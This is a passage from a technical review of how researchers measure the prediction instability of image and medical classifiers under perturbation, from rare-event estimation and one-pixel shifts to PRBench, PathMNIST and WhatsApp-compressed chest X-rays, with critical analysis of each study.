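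A neural network is harder because its flips may lie in several separate regions. If the substitute distribution targets just one of them, an occasional draw can land in another and carry a weight so large that it ruins the average. The 2020 paper therefore searches for the most probable point of every region by solving a series of optimisation problems. The 2021 paper argues that covering the most probable region is often enough, since draws with such large weights almost never occur in a sample of realistic size. It also warns that the resulting estimate can be too low.

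### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues use a method that replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. It requires a number that measures how close a perturbed copy is to flipping. They take s, the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the originally predicted class, so a copy has flipped when s reaches zero. For a single input, the method works as follows:

1. Draw N perturbed copies and compute s for each.
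2. Set a level that only the top tenth of the copies reach. The chance that a random copy reaches it is then about 0.1.
3. Discard the copies below the level, and duplicate randomly chosen survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level. An acceptance rule called Metropolis–Hastings keeps the copies in the right proportions, so that they still follow the original perturbation distribution, restricted to the region above the level.
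5. Set a higher level from the new copies in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the fractions that reached each level. Six fractions of 0.1 give a flip rate of one in a million.

Splitting saves more runs when flips are rarer. In their main experiment, Webb and colleagues set N to 10,000 and M to 1,000, so each round of moves takes ten million runs of the network. A one-in-a-million rate takes five rounds, or 50 million runs, which is half as many as plain sampling needs. Each further tenfold drop in the rate adds one round. At one in a trillion, splitting takes about 110 million runs and plain sampling takes 100 trillion, for roughly the same accuracy if step 4 works perfectly.

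One test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The benchmark includes 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion draws missed 8. Both methods returned zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever flips were common enough to check. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and covered only one image at one noise level, so a whole test set would take a long time.

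The main weakness is in step 4, where the duplicates start in the same place and bias the estimate if they don't spread out enough. Webb and colleagues found that images with more pixels needed more steps, and that the extra steps mattered most for the rarest flips, where there is no plain-sampling estimate to check against.

Splitting also needs a stopping point in case no flip exists, so it returns zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A zero therefore means only that the rate is probably below that minimum. The method also needs the model's scores and a perturbation that can change a little at a time. It suits simulated noise much better than the changes a messaging app makes to a file, because the app returns only the finished version.

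### Fitting a curve to the scores

RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, uses far fewer draws by assuming the shape of the scores' distribution. It perturbs an image about 1,000 times and records each copy's highest score among the labels other than the original one. If these scores follow a normal curve, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed any threshold, even one that no copy reached. If they don't, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitably chosen λ, and tests for normality again. If the transformed scores also fail the test, RoMA reports failure.

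Without the transformation, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 gave normally distributed scores. With it, the method completed 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90.48% in another, which covered all 10,000 images and took 37 minutes. The average failure rate in the second experiment was 2.9% for images of cats and 0.6% for trucks, a difference that a single overall rate would hide. But these averages leave out about a tenth of the images, so they may be off if the missing images are unusually stable or unstable.

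The extrapolation to rare events is more doubtful. A thousand scores contain almost no information about events rarer than one in a thousand, and many curves that look normal in the middle differ by orders of magnitude in the tails. An estimated rate of one in a million therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve, and Levy and Katz are wrong to regard the normality test as a guarantee that the computed probabilities are sound. Assuming normality is fairly harmless for rates of about one per cent, but plain sampling also works at those rates.

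RoMA also deliberately excludes many flips. It counts a wrong label only if its score exceeds a threshold, 60% in the experiments, because Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. In their worked example, the highest wrong score has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and they report a robustness of 95.91%. But a wrong label with a score above 0.5 is always the model's output, and under the fitted curve this happens for about 49% of the copies. The image's flip rate is therefore at least 49%, compared with a failure rate of 4% by their definition.

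### Choosing the perturbation distribution

An interval around the estimated rate accounts only for sampling error, not for any difference between the perturbations in the study and those that occur in use, which is often the larger problem.

Scher and Trügler propose modeling the perturbations separately for each application, and if necessary for each input. For example, a temperature sensor may be noisier in the heat than in the cold, and a percentage cannot rise above 100. For a categorical feature, they suggest a table of the probability that each value is recorded as each other value. A program then draws samples from this perturbation model, runs the classifier on them and counts the changed predictions.

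How much the details of the noise matter depends on the dataset. One comparison, on two standard datasets, tested independent noise in each feature against noise that was correlated between features but had the same total variance. The estimated robustness of individual predictions changed on the Iris flower measurements but hardly changed on the Ionosphere radar data.

They also write that the approach is bound to fail when inputs have many dimensions. This seems too pessimistic for measuring a flip rate. The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) doesn't include the number of dimensions, so 10,000 draws estimate a 5% rate equally well for four flower measurements and for 150,528 pixel values. More dimensions do make it harder to write down a realistic distribution and to find very rare flips.

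Wang, Webb and Rainforth are less concerned about the choice of perturbation distribution. They conclude that robustness generalises well across distributions, so a developer need not know the exact one in advance. Their evidence is about training. For example, networks trained on handwritten digits with heavy-tailed Cauchy noise also did fairly well on uniform noise. Their CIFAR-10 results show the limits of this generalisation. The table gives accuracy on test images for networks trained and tested with uniform noise of different maximum sizes. A size of 0.157 is about 8 of the 255 steps of pixel brightness.

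| Noise in training | Tested without noise | Tested with noise up to 0.157 | Tested with noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% |
| Up to 0.157 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| Up to 0.5 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% |

The network trained with mild noise is 4 points better than the one trained with strong noise when the test noise is mild, and 14 points worse when it is strong, so which network is more robust depends on the strength of the noise. For the network trained without noise, the drop in accuracy means that instability is at least 3.5% in mild noise and 35.3% in strong noise. Webb and colleagues also found that gains at one noise size may not extend to another. They trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its resistance to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its resistance to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of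 training.

Another approach, when the distribution of input changes is unknown, is to look for the worst one. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define robustness as the lowest probability of a correct label across an allowed set of distributions. They approximate it by training a mixture of Gaussian distributions to cause as many errors as possible while changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They evaluate only images that the model originally classified correctly, so one minus their score is a flip rate. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the flip rate was 23.7% under the learned distribution, compared with 2.8% under uniform noise and just under 5% under Gaussian or Laplace noise.

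The ranking of the models also changed. ResNet18 was the most stable of four networks under all three standard kinds of noise, but only third under the learned distribution, where ResNet50 was best. Someone who chose between the two by their stability under Gaussian noise could well choose the wrong one.

The worst distribution may not be realistic, because the search tunes the noise to the particular classifier. The paper proves that if the set includes every distribution within the pixel limit, the measure becomes ordinary adversarial robustness, because the noise can then put all its probability on the most damaging change to each image. The assessor still has to choose which distributions to allow.

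The defined quantity is a lower bound on robustness, but a search that stops too early gives an estimate above the true minimum. This evidently happened for ResNet18. The paper proves that noise allowed to depend on the image can lower robustness at least as much as noise that is not, yet the search over image-dependent noise ended at a robustness of 84.2%, and the search over image-independent noise at 73.3%. Noise that depended only on the correct label lowered robustness to 64.9%, well below the 76.3% in the paper's main comparison. The figures are better read as proof that some noise distribution lowers robustness at least this much than as a guaranteed minimum.

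In a practical study, real perturbed copies are usually the best choice if they are available. Otherwise, researchers can simulate perturbations from several plausible distributions at several sizes and report a rate for each. If the models rank in the same order every time, the choice of distribution and size matters less.

### Agreement beyond chance

Medical papers often report agreement as kappa instead of a flip rate, as the fracture studies did. The standard form, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance as follows:

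κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is one minus the flip rate. The chance agreement p_e is the agreement we'd expect if the copies' labels kept their overall frequencies but were independent of the originals' labels. With two classes, p_e is the share of originals labeled positive times the share of copies labeled positive, plus the same product for the negative label.

Suppose a model labels half of 1,000 originals and half of their perturbed copies "positive", and 50 pairs flip. Then p_o is 0.95, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.90. If the model instead labels only 5% of each set "positive" and 50 pairs still flip, p_e rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.47. The flip rate is 5% in both cases, but kappa is lower in the second because half of the model's positive predictions become negative when the input is perturbed.

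When nearly all outputs fall in one class, kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement. In the adnexal-mass study, Zhang and colleagues ran each model three times on every report without altering the text, so the differences came from the models' random sampling and not from a perturbation. All three runs received the same quality grade for 81.4% of reports with DeepSeek-R1 and 84.2% with GPT-4, but kappa was 0.138 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.005 for GPT-4. They used a weighted form of Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two runs and penalises larger disagreements more. They attribute the low values to almost every output getting the top grade, and consider the raw agreement more meaningful in practice.

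That is reasonable, but GPT-4's kappa is still somewhat informative. If each run had an independent 5.6% chance of missing the top grade on every report, all three runs would have agreed on about 84.2% of reports. A kappa near zero is consistent with this kind of random failure, where no report is especially hard. Running the model again and taking a majority vote should then remove most failures, and after the vote GPT-4 failed on only one of 215 reports.

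Kappa is a poor replacement for the flip rate because it depends on both instability and how common each class is, and it is very imprecise when the rare class has few cases. With two classes, it is clearer to report the flip rate together with the share of positive predictions that stay positive and the share of negative predictions that stay negative.

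## Experiments with computer-generated changes to images and laboratory data

The easiest way to make an altered copy of an input is with a computer program. A program can shift a photograph by exactly one pixel, or add noise of a stated size to a laboratory reading, and repeat this thousands of times. Other researchers can later test a newer model with the same changes. The experimenter also knows exactly how the copy differs from the original, so a change in the model's output is easier to trace to its cause than when a file has passed through a phone and a messaging app.

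The drawback is that the experimenter chooses the changes, and nothing in the experiment shows how often they occur in use.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them, on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. Three of the networks came from the software library Keras and three from PyTorch. Such networks expect a square image of fixed size, typically 224 × 224 pixels, so the photographs need cropping or resizing first. Azulay and Weiss made their pairs of images in four ways:

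- **Crop:** take a random square from the photograph, resize it to 224 × 224, and shift the square diagonally by one pixel to make the second image.
- **Black background:** shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black square, and move it by one pixel.
- **Filled background:** do the same, but fill the background with weighted averages of nearby pixels.
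- **Rescaling:** keep the shrunken photograph in place on the black square and change its size by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

The share of pairs with different labels ranged from about 5% to nearly 30%. For five of the networks, they give exact figures for two of the methods:

| Network | Library | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
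| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

With 1,000 images, a flip rate of 29% has a 95% interval of about 26% to 32%, so chance can't explain the differences between the two methods or between the two versions of ResNet50. The two versions share an architecture but have different trained weights, and one flips more than twice as often as the other on cropped photographs. A flip rate therefore applies to a particular trained model, and a study that reports one for "ResNet50" should name the version.

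The size of the score changes behind these flips is less clear. For the Keras ResNet50 on black backgrounds, the top class's score changed by 0.093 on average across all pairs. The average change for the 29% of pairs that flipped could be as high as 0.32, if they accounted for all of the change, or very small, if most of it came from pairs that kept their label. An average over the flipped pairs alone would show how many were near ties.

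### Why one pixel matters

Convolution by itself shouldn't cause this problem. If an object moves one pixel to the right, so do the filters' responses. Many networks then add up or average each filter's responses over the whole image, which gives the same result wherever the object is.

The instability comes from subsampling, in which networks repeatedly discard responses to save computation, for example by keeping only every second one. Suppose a filter responds with 1 when it is centred exactly on a dog's eye and with 0 everywhere else. If the network keeps only the responses at even-numbered positions, they add up to 1 when the eye is at position 10 and 0 when it is at position 11.

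A smoother response would avoid this. By the sampling theorem, a signal can be reconstructed exactly from regular samples if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Azulay and Weiss use this to prove when the total survives subsampling. If r(x) is the response at position x and the network keeps only the positions xᵢ, the theorem allows us to write

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

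where B is a fixed interpolation curve. Summing both sides over all x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the sum of B over all positions. The total over the kept samples is therefore a constant fraction of the full total, which doesn't change when the object moves.

Trained networks don't meet this condition, because their filters respond sharply and they subsample many times. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees an unchanged output only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 3,600.

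Azulay and Weiss support this explanation with two experiments. First, they trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks and found that a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels in the early layers, and more in deeper ones. This fits the theory, but deeper layers differ in other ways too. For a more direct test, they trained a network without any subsampling on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and shifts no longer changed its output. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of the same kind of network with subsampling. Removing subsampling requires too much computation to be practical for large images.

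### Untypical photographs

The networks were not trained on shrunken photographs on black squares, so a high flip rate on them may not matter in practice. Azulay and Weiss respond to this objection by distinguishing full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to its training images. Their results do show that the networks are not fully invariant, but they don't show how often flips would occur on ordinary photographs.

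In later experiments, the researchers varied the size of the embedded photograph. The flip rate was about 10% near the size the networks expect, and about 30% near 100 pixels for the more modern networks. They then returned to cropped photographs, a kind the networks had seen in training, and measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The flip rate was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical.

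Unfamiliar images raise the flip rate, but flips also occur in images with ordinary cropping. ImageNet's photographers tended to centre their subjects. Most pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups of the face, so a dog photographed from a distance among other objects is untypical. A flip rate measured on well-framed benchmark photographs may therefore underestimate the rate for users who frame their pictures differently.

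This also explains why training on randomly cropped images, which includes shifted copies, doesn't solve the problem. In experiments on CIFAR-10, extra training on shifted images reduced flips mainly for test images made in the same way, because the networks had learned to ignore shifts only in images similar to those they were trained on.

### Blurring before subsampling

Signal-processing textbooks recommend blurring a signal before subsampling it, which is called anti-aliasing. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added this step to standard networks. His example uses max-pooling, a common operation that replaces each group of neighbouring values with the largest one:

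1. Start with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1.
2. Shift the signal by one position and do the same. The result is now 1, 1, 1, 1, so the total has risen from 2 to 4.
3. To correct this, take the maximum at every position, blur the result, and only then keep every second value. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which both add up to 3.

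Zhang measured how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of an image. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the strongest of three blurs raised this rate from 89.20% to 91.31%. The flip rate, or how often the two labels differ, fell by about a fifth, from 10.8% to 8.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.16% to 77.04%. Doubling the number of layers instead (ResNet101) reduced the flip rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

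Blur reduced the flip rate much more on CIFAR-10. For a VGG network trained without shifted images, the rate fell from 11.9% to 1.9%. Training on shifted images lowered it to 3.4% without blur and 1.2% with blur. When Zhang let training adjust the blur as well, the network became less consistent. He points out that ordinary training does not explicitly reward consistency.

Azulay and Weiss tested anti-aliased ImageNet networks with their own methods and found that a one-pixel shift could still change about 15% of labels on embedded photographs. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps between layers. For example, the signals 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 differ by a shift of one. Blurring and subsampling turn them into 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both add up to 8 but distribute that total differently. If the next step discards every value below 5, the first signal disappears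 and the second keeps its 6.

All these networks date from the 2010s, so their flip rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current models. Newer vision transformers first cut an image into a grid of patches. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of the patches, so the label may change too, and how often this happens has to be measured.

### ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a wider range of changes with ImageNet-P, a benchmark built from ImageNet's validation photographs. It covers two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, and four geometric changes (translation, rotation, tilt and scale). For each photograph and each kind of change there is a sequence of more than 30 frames. With m sequences of n frames, the flip probability of a network f is

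FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) ]

where i runs over the sequences, j runs from 2 to n, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich present this as an estimate of the probability that a perturbation changes the prediction. But most of the frames used as originals have already been altered several times, whereas a user usually wants to know whether the altered image gets the same label as the unaltered one.

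The flip probability sets only a lower limit on the share of later frames that disagree with the first. If two neighbouring frames have different labels, at least one of them must disagree with the first frame. Each frame has at most two neighbours, so the share that disagrees is at least half the flip probability. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences, or about 4.7 label changes in 30 steps. The share of later frames that disagree with the original photograph could therefore be anywhere from 7.8% to 100%.

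For noise, the formula uses f(x₁), the label of the clean photograph, in place of f(xⱼ₋₁). An average over all ten perturbations therefore mixes two different quantities. In Zhang's results for ResNet50, the average flip probability was 7.92%, but it was 14.0% and 17.4% for the two kinds of noise and averaged 6.0% for the other eight perturbations. The two noise tests therefore contributed 40% of the total across all ten.

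Normalising by AlexNet's flip probabilities, which is meant to adjust for the difficulty of each perturbation, turns ResNet50's flip probability of 7.92% into a "mean flip rate" of 58.0%. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) normalises this way, while *RobustART* (2021) averages the flip probabilities directly. The direct average is easier to interpret, but a separate figure for each perturbation is better still.

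Anti-aliasing reduced ResNet50's average flip probability from 7.92% to 6.90%. The largest relative reduction was for translation, from 4.9% to 3.8%, as the theory would predict. Flip probability also fell by about 12% under noise, but it rose slightly under brightness changes, from 3.03% to 3.15%.

The measured flip rate depends heavily on the test. For the PyTorch version of ResNet50, published flip rates for shifted images are 4.9% between neighbouring frames of ImageNet-P, 6.1% for one-pixel shifts of crops, 10.8% between two random shifts, and 20% for one-pixel shifts on a black background.

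Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that accuracy on corrupted images was a poor predictor of stability. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, made VGG-19 more accurate on corrupted images but less stable on ImageNet-P. Two networks designed to process images at several scales were more accurate on corrupted images but not noticeably more stable.

### Gene measurements with known uncertainty

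With laboratory data, an experimenter can base the size of the random changes on the estimated measurement error. *A comprehensive sensitivity analysis of microarray breast cancer classification under feature variability* (Sontrop, Moerland and colleagues, 2009) did this for classifiers that predict whether a breast tumour will spread within five years. The inputs came from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample.

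The researchers trained each classifier on 80% of the patients in a dataset, using between 1 and 100 genes. For each remaining patient, they drew 1,000 alternative sets of gene measurements, taking each value from a distribution centred on the actual measurement, with a spread equal to its estimated uncertainty. They repeated the procedure for 50 random divisions of the patients.

Their measure is the minority assignment percentage. If p₀ and p₁ are the percentages of a patient's 1,000 copies that the classifier assigns to each class, it is

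map = min(p₀, p₁)

The minority assignment percentage runs from 0%, when all copies get the same label, to 50%, when they split evenly. Unlike the per-input flip rate, it doesn't depend on the prediction for the original measurements. If 60% of the copies get a different label from the original, the flip rate is 60% but the minority assignment percentage is 40%. The two are equal when the original prediction matches the majority label, as it always does for a linear classifier with Gaussian noise.

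Sontrop and colleagues count a patient's classification as unstable if the minority assignment percentage exceeds 35%, a level they describe as almost random. This criterion is strict. For a linear classifier with Gaussian noise, it would count a patient as unstable only if their score lies within 0.39 standard deviations of the threshold, measured by the noise in the score. A patient one standard deviation away would count as stable, even though their prediction flips in about one copy out of six.

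The table gives the average percentage of unstable patients across six datasets from one type of microarray. It excludes RMA, a method of processing the raw data.

| Classifier | Fewer than 10 genes | 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid (most similar class average) | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest (vote among decision trees) | 11.8% | 5.3% |
| Three most similar patients | 11.3% | 8.8% |
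| Single most similar patient | 15.5% | 10.6% |

Using more genes made every classifier more stable, probably because independent measurement errors partly cancel out. That would also explain why relying on a single similar patient was the least stable method. These percentages are the share of patients who exceed the cut-off, not flip rates. If 5% of patients exceed it, the average minority assignment percentage could be anywhere from 1.75% to almost 36%.

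They also tested a 70-gene signature that an earlier study had proposed for predicting the spread of breast cancer. Seven of the 106 patients had a minority assignment percentage of at least 25%, so a repeat measurement with errors of the assumed size could quite easily have reversed their prognosis.

These results are only as realistic as the error estimates behind them. With RMA, the estimated errors were smaller and classifications looked more stable, but Sontrop and colleagues couldn't tell whether RMA underestimates the errors or the other methods overestimate them. Their simulation also draws each gene's error separately, so it doesn't represent a fault that affects many genes together, such as a badly washed chip. Still, estimated errors are a better basis for a perturbation distribution than an arbitrary noise level. Sontrop and colleagues had also tried artificial noise, but abandoned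 it because it was always much too weak or much too strong.

Stability did not guarantee good predictions here either. One type of support vector machine was very stable on some datasets but performed poorly. For most of the classifiers, the average of sensitivity and specificity was only 60% to 75%, so stable predictions were often wrong.

### PRBench

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 image classifiers, including vision transformers, under random noise. For each test image that a model classifies correctly, it estimates the probability that a noisy copy also gets the correct label, then averages over those images. One minus this average is the flip rate for correctly classified images.

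Their results support this restriction. One network classified 83.83% of unaltered images correctly and scored 99.63% under mild noise. If the score covered all images, noise would have had to correct nearly all of the network's mistakes. However, the gaps the paper reports between training and test scores must be calculated differently. For an ordinarily trained network, it reports a test score of 97.64% and a gap of 6.24 points, which would imply an impossible training score of 103.88%.

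They exclude misclassified images because they don't consider consistently wrong answers robust. That definition of robustness is sensible, but it makes the result narrower than prediction instability, which also counts changes to predictions that were wrong to begin with.

The table shows flip rates for three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and the column headings give its maximum size.

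| Training | Accuracy without noise | Flips at 0.03 | Flips at 0.08 | Flips at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 2.4% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 14.7% |
| With worst-case changes | 83.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The network trained on worst-case changes has the lowest flip rate, and PRBench concludes that such training generally improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it. But each network is scored only on the images it gets right, so each row covers a different set of images. The network in the last row is 11 points less accurate before the images are changed, and its flip rate doesn't reflect that loss.

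Multiplying accuracy by the share of labels that don't flip gives the percentage of all images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. At the three noise sizes, this is 92.8%, 89.8% and 79.6% for the network trained with Gaussian noise, and 83.5%, 82.1% and 79.5% for the one trained on worst-case changes. By this measure, the network trained with Gaussian noise is clearly better in mild and moderate noise, and the two are nearly equal in strong noise. Someone choosing a model for everyday use would probably prefer the network trained with Gaussian noise, although it offers much less protection against an attacker.

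PRBench also shows that flips are concentrated in a small share of images. For the ordinary network at a noise size of 0.03, the average flip rate was 2.4%. About 90% of the correctly classified images had a flip rate of at most 1%, while about 5% had a rate above 10%. The published thresholds imply that this 5% accounts for at least 47% of the flips. Perturbing each image repeatedly could therefore identify many of the predictions likely to change.

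### Tissue images in PathMNIST

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao applied the PRBench protocol to PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They used 7,180 of these for testing and simulated six kinds of corruption. Their ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 40.20% under motion blur, 66.03% under defocus, and 77.03% under changes in colour saturation. For changes in brightness, its probabilistic robustness was 62.84% in one direction and 76.83% in the other.

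The study's formula compares each corrupted copy with the correct label, not with the original prediction, so the meaning of these figures depends on which images they include. PRBench scores only images that the model originally classified correctly. The PathMNIST study refers to PRBench's protocol, which suggests it did the same, but it doesn't restate the restriction. If it did apply the restriction, motion blur changed 59.8% of correct predictions. If it instead averaged over all images, 40.20% is the accuracy on blurred copies.

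Either way, the model changed its answer on more than half of the test images:

- If the score covers only correct originals, the flips among them amount to 0.9068 × 59.8% = 54.2% of all images. The originals that the model got wrong could add up to 9.3 points, so instability is between 54% and 64%.
- If the score covers all images, the error rate rises from 9.32% to 59.80%. The bounds from the two error rates then put instability between 50% and 69%.

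For the more harmful brightness change, the same calculation gives 34% to 43% on the first reading and 28% to 46% on the second. The choice of reading also affects the study's comparison of robustness with accuracy on clean images. If the score covers only images whose originals the model classified correctly, the figure without corruption is 100%, not 90.68%, so the drops are larger than they appear.

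The larger ResNet-50 was more robust than ResNet-18 to defocus (72.32%), but the two hardly differed under changes in saturation (76.89%) or motion blur (40.74%), the most damaging corruption.

It is harder to say whether these flips are faults in the models. The study describes the corruptions as realistic and gives camera defocus and worn equipment as possible causes, but it doesn't state how strong the corruptions were or how often a laboratory would encounter them. It also doesn't report whether a pathologist checked that the tissue type was still recognisable in the blurred images.

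## The same picture sent through a messaging app or taken with different phones

Researchers who simulate blur have to guess how much blur a real camera produces. They can avoid guessing by putting their pictures through the phones and apps that people use, which makes the changes realistic. But then they can't set the size of the change, and they often can't tell which step changed the model's prediction. Most of these studies also send or photograph each picture only once per condition.

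### Chest X-rays over WhatsApp

India has about one radiologist for every 100,000 people, and most work in cities, far from many of the clinics that take X-rays. When COVID-19 arrived, doctors wanted to use chest X-rays to decide quickly whom to treat first, and several developers offered software to read them. With one service, XraySetu, a doctor sent an X-ray over WhatsApp and received an automated report. Clinics already knew how to use WhatsApp, and it works over slow connections because it compresses pictures heavily.

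Antony and colleagues built a dataset called WaCXR to test what this compression does to the report. They started with 6,562 test images from COVID-Net, a public collection of chest X-rays: 1,750 were normal and 4,812 came from COVID-19 patients. They sent the files through WhatsApp to a single phone number, one per minute, and used the time stamps to match each copy to its original. The average file shrank by about 95%, from about 1 MB to 53 KB.

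This procedure tests only the app. Doctors often photograph the X-ray with a phone before sending it, which can add glare and tilt, so a clinic would probably see more flips than WaCXR shows. The "originals" were also JPEG files, so they may already have lost some detail.

The study treats WhatsApp's effect as a random perturbation, but compression is closer to a fixed function. If WhatsApp compresses a given file the same way every time, a given model's flip rate on each X-ray is either 0% or 100%, and a doctor who doubts a report and sends the file again will get the same report. Sending some of the files several times would have shown whether the compression varies.

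The result also applies to only one version of the app with one group of settings, and an update could change the flip rate for every clinic at once.

### The PI Scores of eight models

Antony and colleagues ran eight models on WaCXR. Four use general image-recognition architectures, and the other four are versions of COVID-Net, a network that its developers designed for this task and released with the image collection. The PI Score is the percentage of pairs that flip. The last column converts this percentage into a number of X-rays.

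| Model | PI Score | Flips in 6,562 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDNet-CXR-Small | 4.36% | 286 |
| COVIDNet-CXR3-B | 4.49% | 295 |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-C | 4.60% | 302 |
| VGG-19 | 4.82% | 316 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 6.28% | 412 |
| XceptionNet | 7.12% | 467 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.50% | 492 |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-B | 11.71% | 768 |

The most and least stable models are both versions of COVID-Net, so the choice of version matters more here than the choice between COVID-Net and a general architecture. The order of the four most stable models is uncertain because their scores lie within half a percentage point of each other and each has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. The study reports no confidence intervals. It also doesn't report how many X-rays flipped for both models in a pair, which readers would need to apply McNemar's test.

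More seriously, the study doesn't report the direction of the flips. A change from "positive" to "negative" could send an infected patient home, while the opposite change might lead to an unnecessary test. The direction also affects how well the scores apply elsewhere, because 73% of the WaCXR images show COVID-19, far more than in most clinics. If all 492 of ResNet-50's flips were among the COVID-19 images, 10.2% of those images flipped, which would give an instability of 1.0% in a clinic where one patient in ten has COVID-19. If they were all among the normal images, 28.1% of those flipped, and the instability in the same clinic would be 25.3%. Publishing a flip rate for each class would remove this uncertainty.

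The training set also contained only 110 images of COVID-19, compared with 7,966 normal images and 5,451 of pneumonia. To balance the classes, Antony and colleagues repeated each COVID-19 image about 50 times, matching the number of pneumonia images. They also shifted, rotated, flipped and zoomed the training images and changed their intensity, but none of these changes resembles compression. With so few original COVID-19 images, a network may draw its decision boundary in the wrong place and leave many patients close to it. A model trained on thousands of COVID-19 patients could be much more stable.

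The scores therefore mainly describe models trained during the early shortage of data. The architectures date from 2014 to 2020, so the scores provide little evidence about current ones.

### Training on several tasks

As a remedy, Antony and colleagues propose multi-task learning, which trains one network to do several related tasks. Their model, COVIDMT, has a shared base network that turns an X-ray into a list of features, followed by a small separate network for each of six tasks. One task is to detect COVID-19. Four are to detect infiltration, effusion, atelectasis and nodules, using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The sixth is to draw a box around signs of pneumonia, using images from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Training minimises the average error over the six tasks, so features that help with only one are less useful.

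They built COVIDMT on ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, two of the models that had done worst on a combination of flips and a second measure, described below. The average PI Score fell from about 7% to 4.2%, or about 28 fewer flips per 1,000 X-rays, which the study reports as a 40% reduction. The PI Score fell as they added the tasks one at a time.

It is unclear whether the extra tasks or the extra X-rays caused the improvement. COVID-Net's training set has 13,527 images. The RSNA task adds 22,638, and the NIH tasks add at least 18,900 more, so COVIDMT learned from at least four times as many X-rays as the networks it replaced. Adding tasks one by one doesn't separate the two explanations, because new tasks also added new images. A fairer comparison would train a single-task network first on the same additional X-rays and then on COVID-19.

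The choice of starting models also makes COVIDMT's improvement look more impressive. Three versions of COVID-Net had scores between 4.36% and 4.60% without any extra tasks, so COVIDMT brought two weak models to about the level that other models had already reached. Antony and colleagues selected those two partly for their high scores. If scores vary by chance between training runs, models chosen this way will tend to improve when retrained, even without COVIDMT. Training each model several times would show how large this effect is.

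A more obvious remedy is to train on WhatsApp copies. The 2023 study avoids this because the gain might not carry over to other apps. *CheXwhatsApp* (Antony, Porana et al., 2025) published 141,804 pairs of original and WhatsApp-compressed X-rays and reported that the dataset improves the stability and explainability of leading models "by up to 80%". (The abstract on the conference website gives 175,029 pairs.) The 80% is the best case. If it is a relative reduction in flips, it could mean a drop from 5% to 1% or from 20% to 4%, and a clinic would find it hard to rely on a model that still flips 4% of the time.

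### Heatmaps outside the lungs

The second measure in the WhatsApp study, the out-of-lung score, is based on which part of the X-ray a prediction depends on. GradCAM, a visualization method, produces a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to the output. Antony and colleagues used another network to outline the lungs and calculated how much of each heatmap lay inside the outline. The score is the percentage of images for which this share is below 40%.

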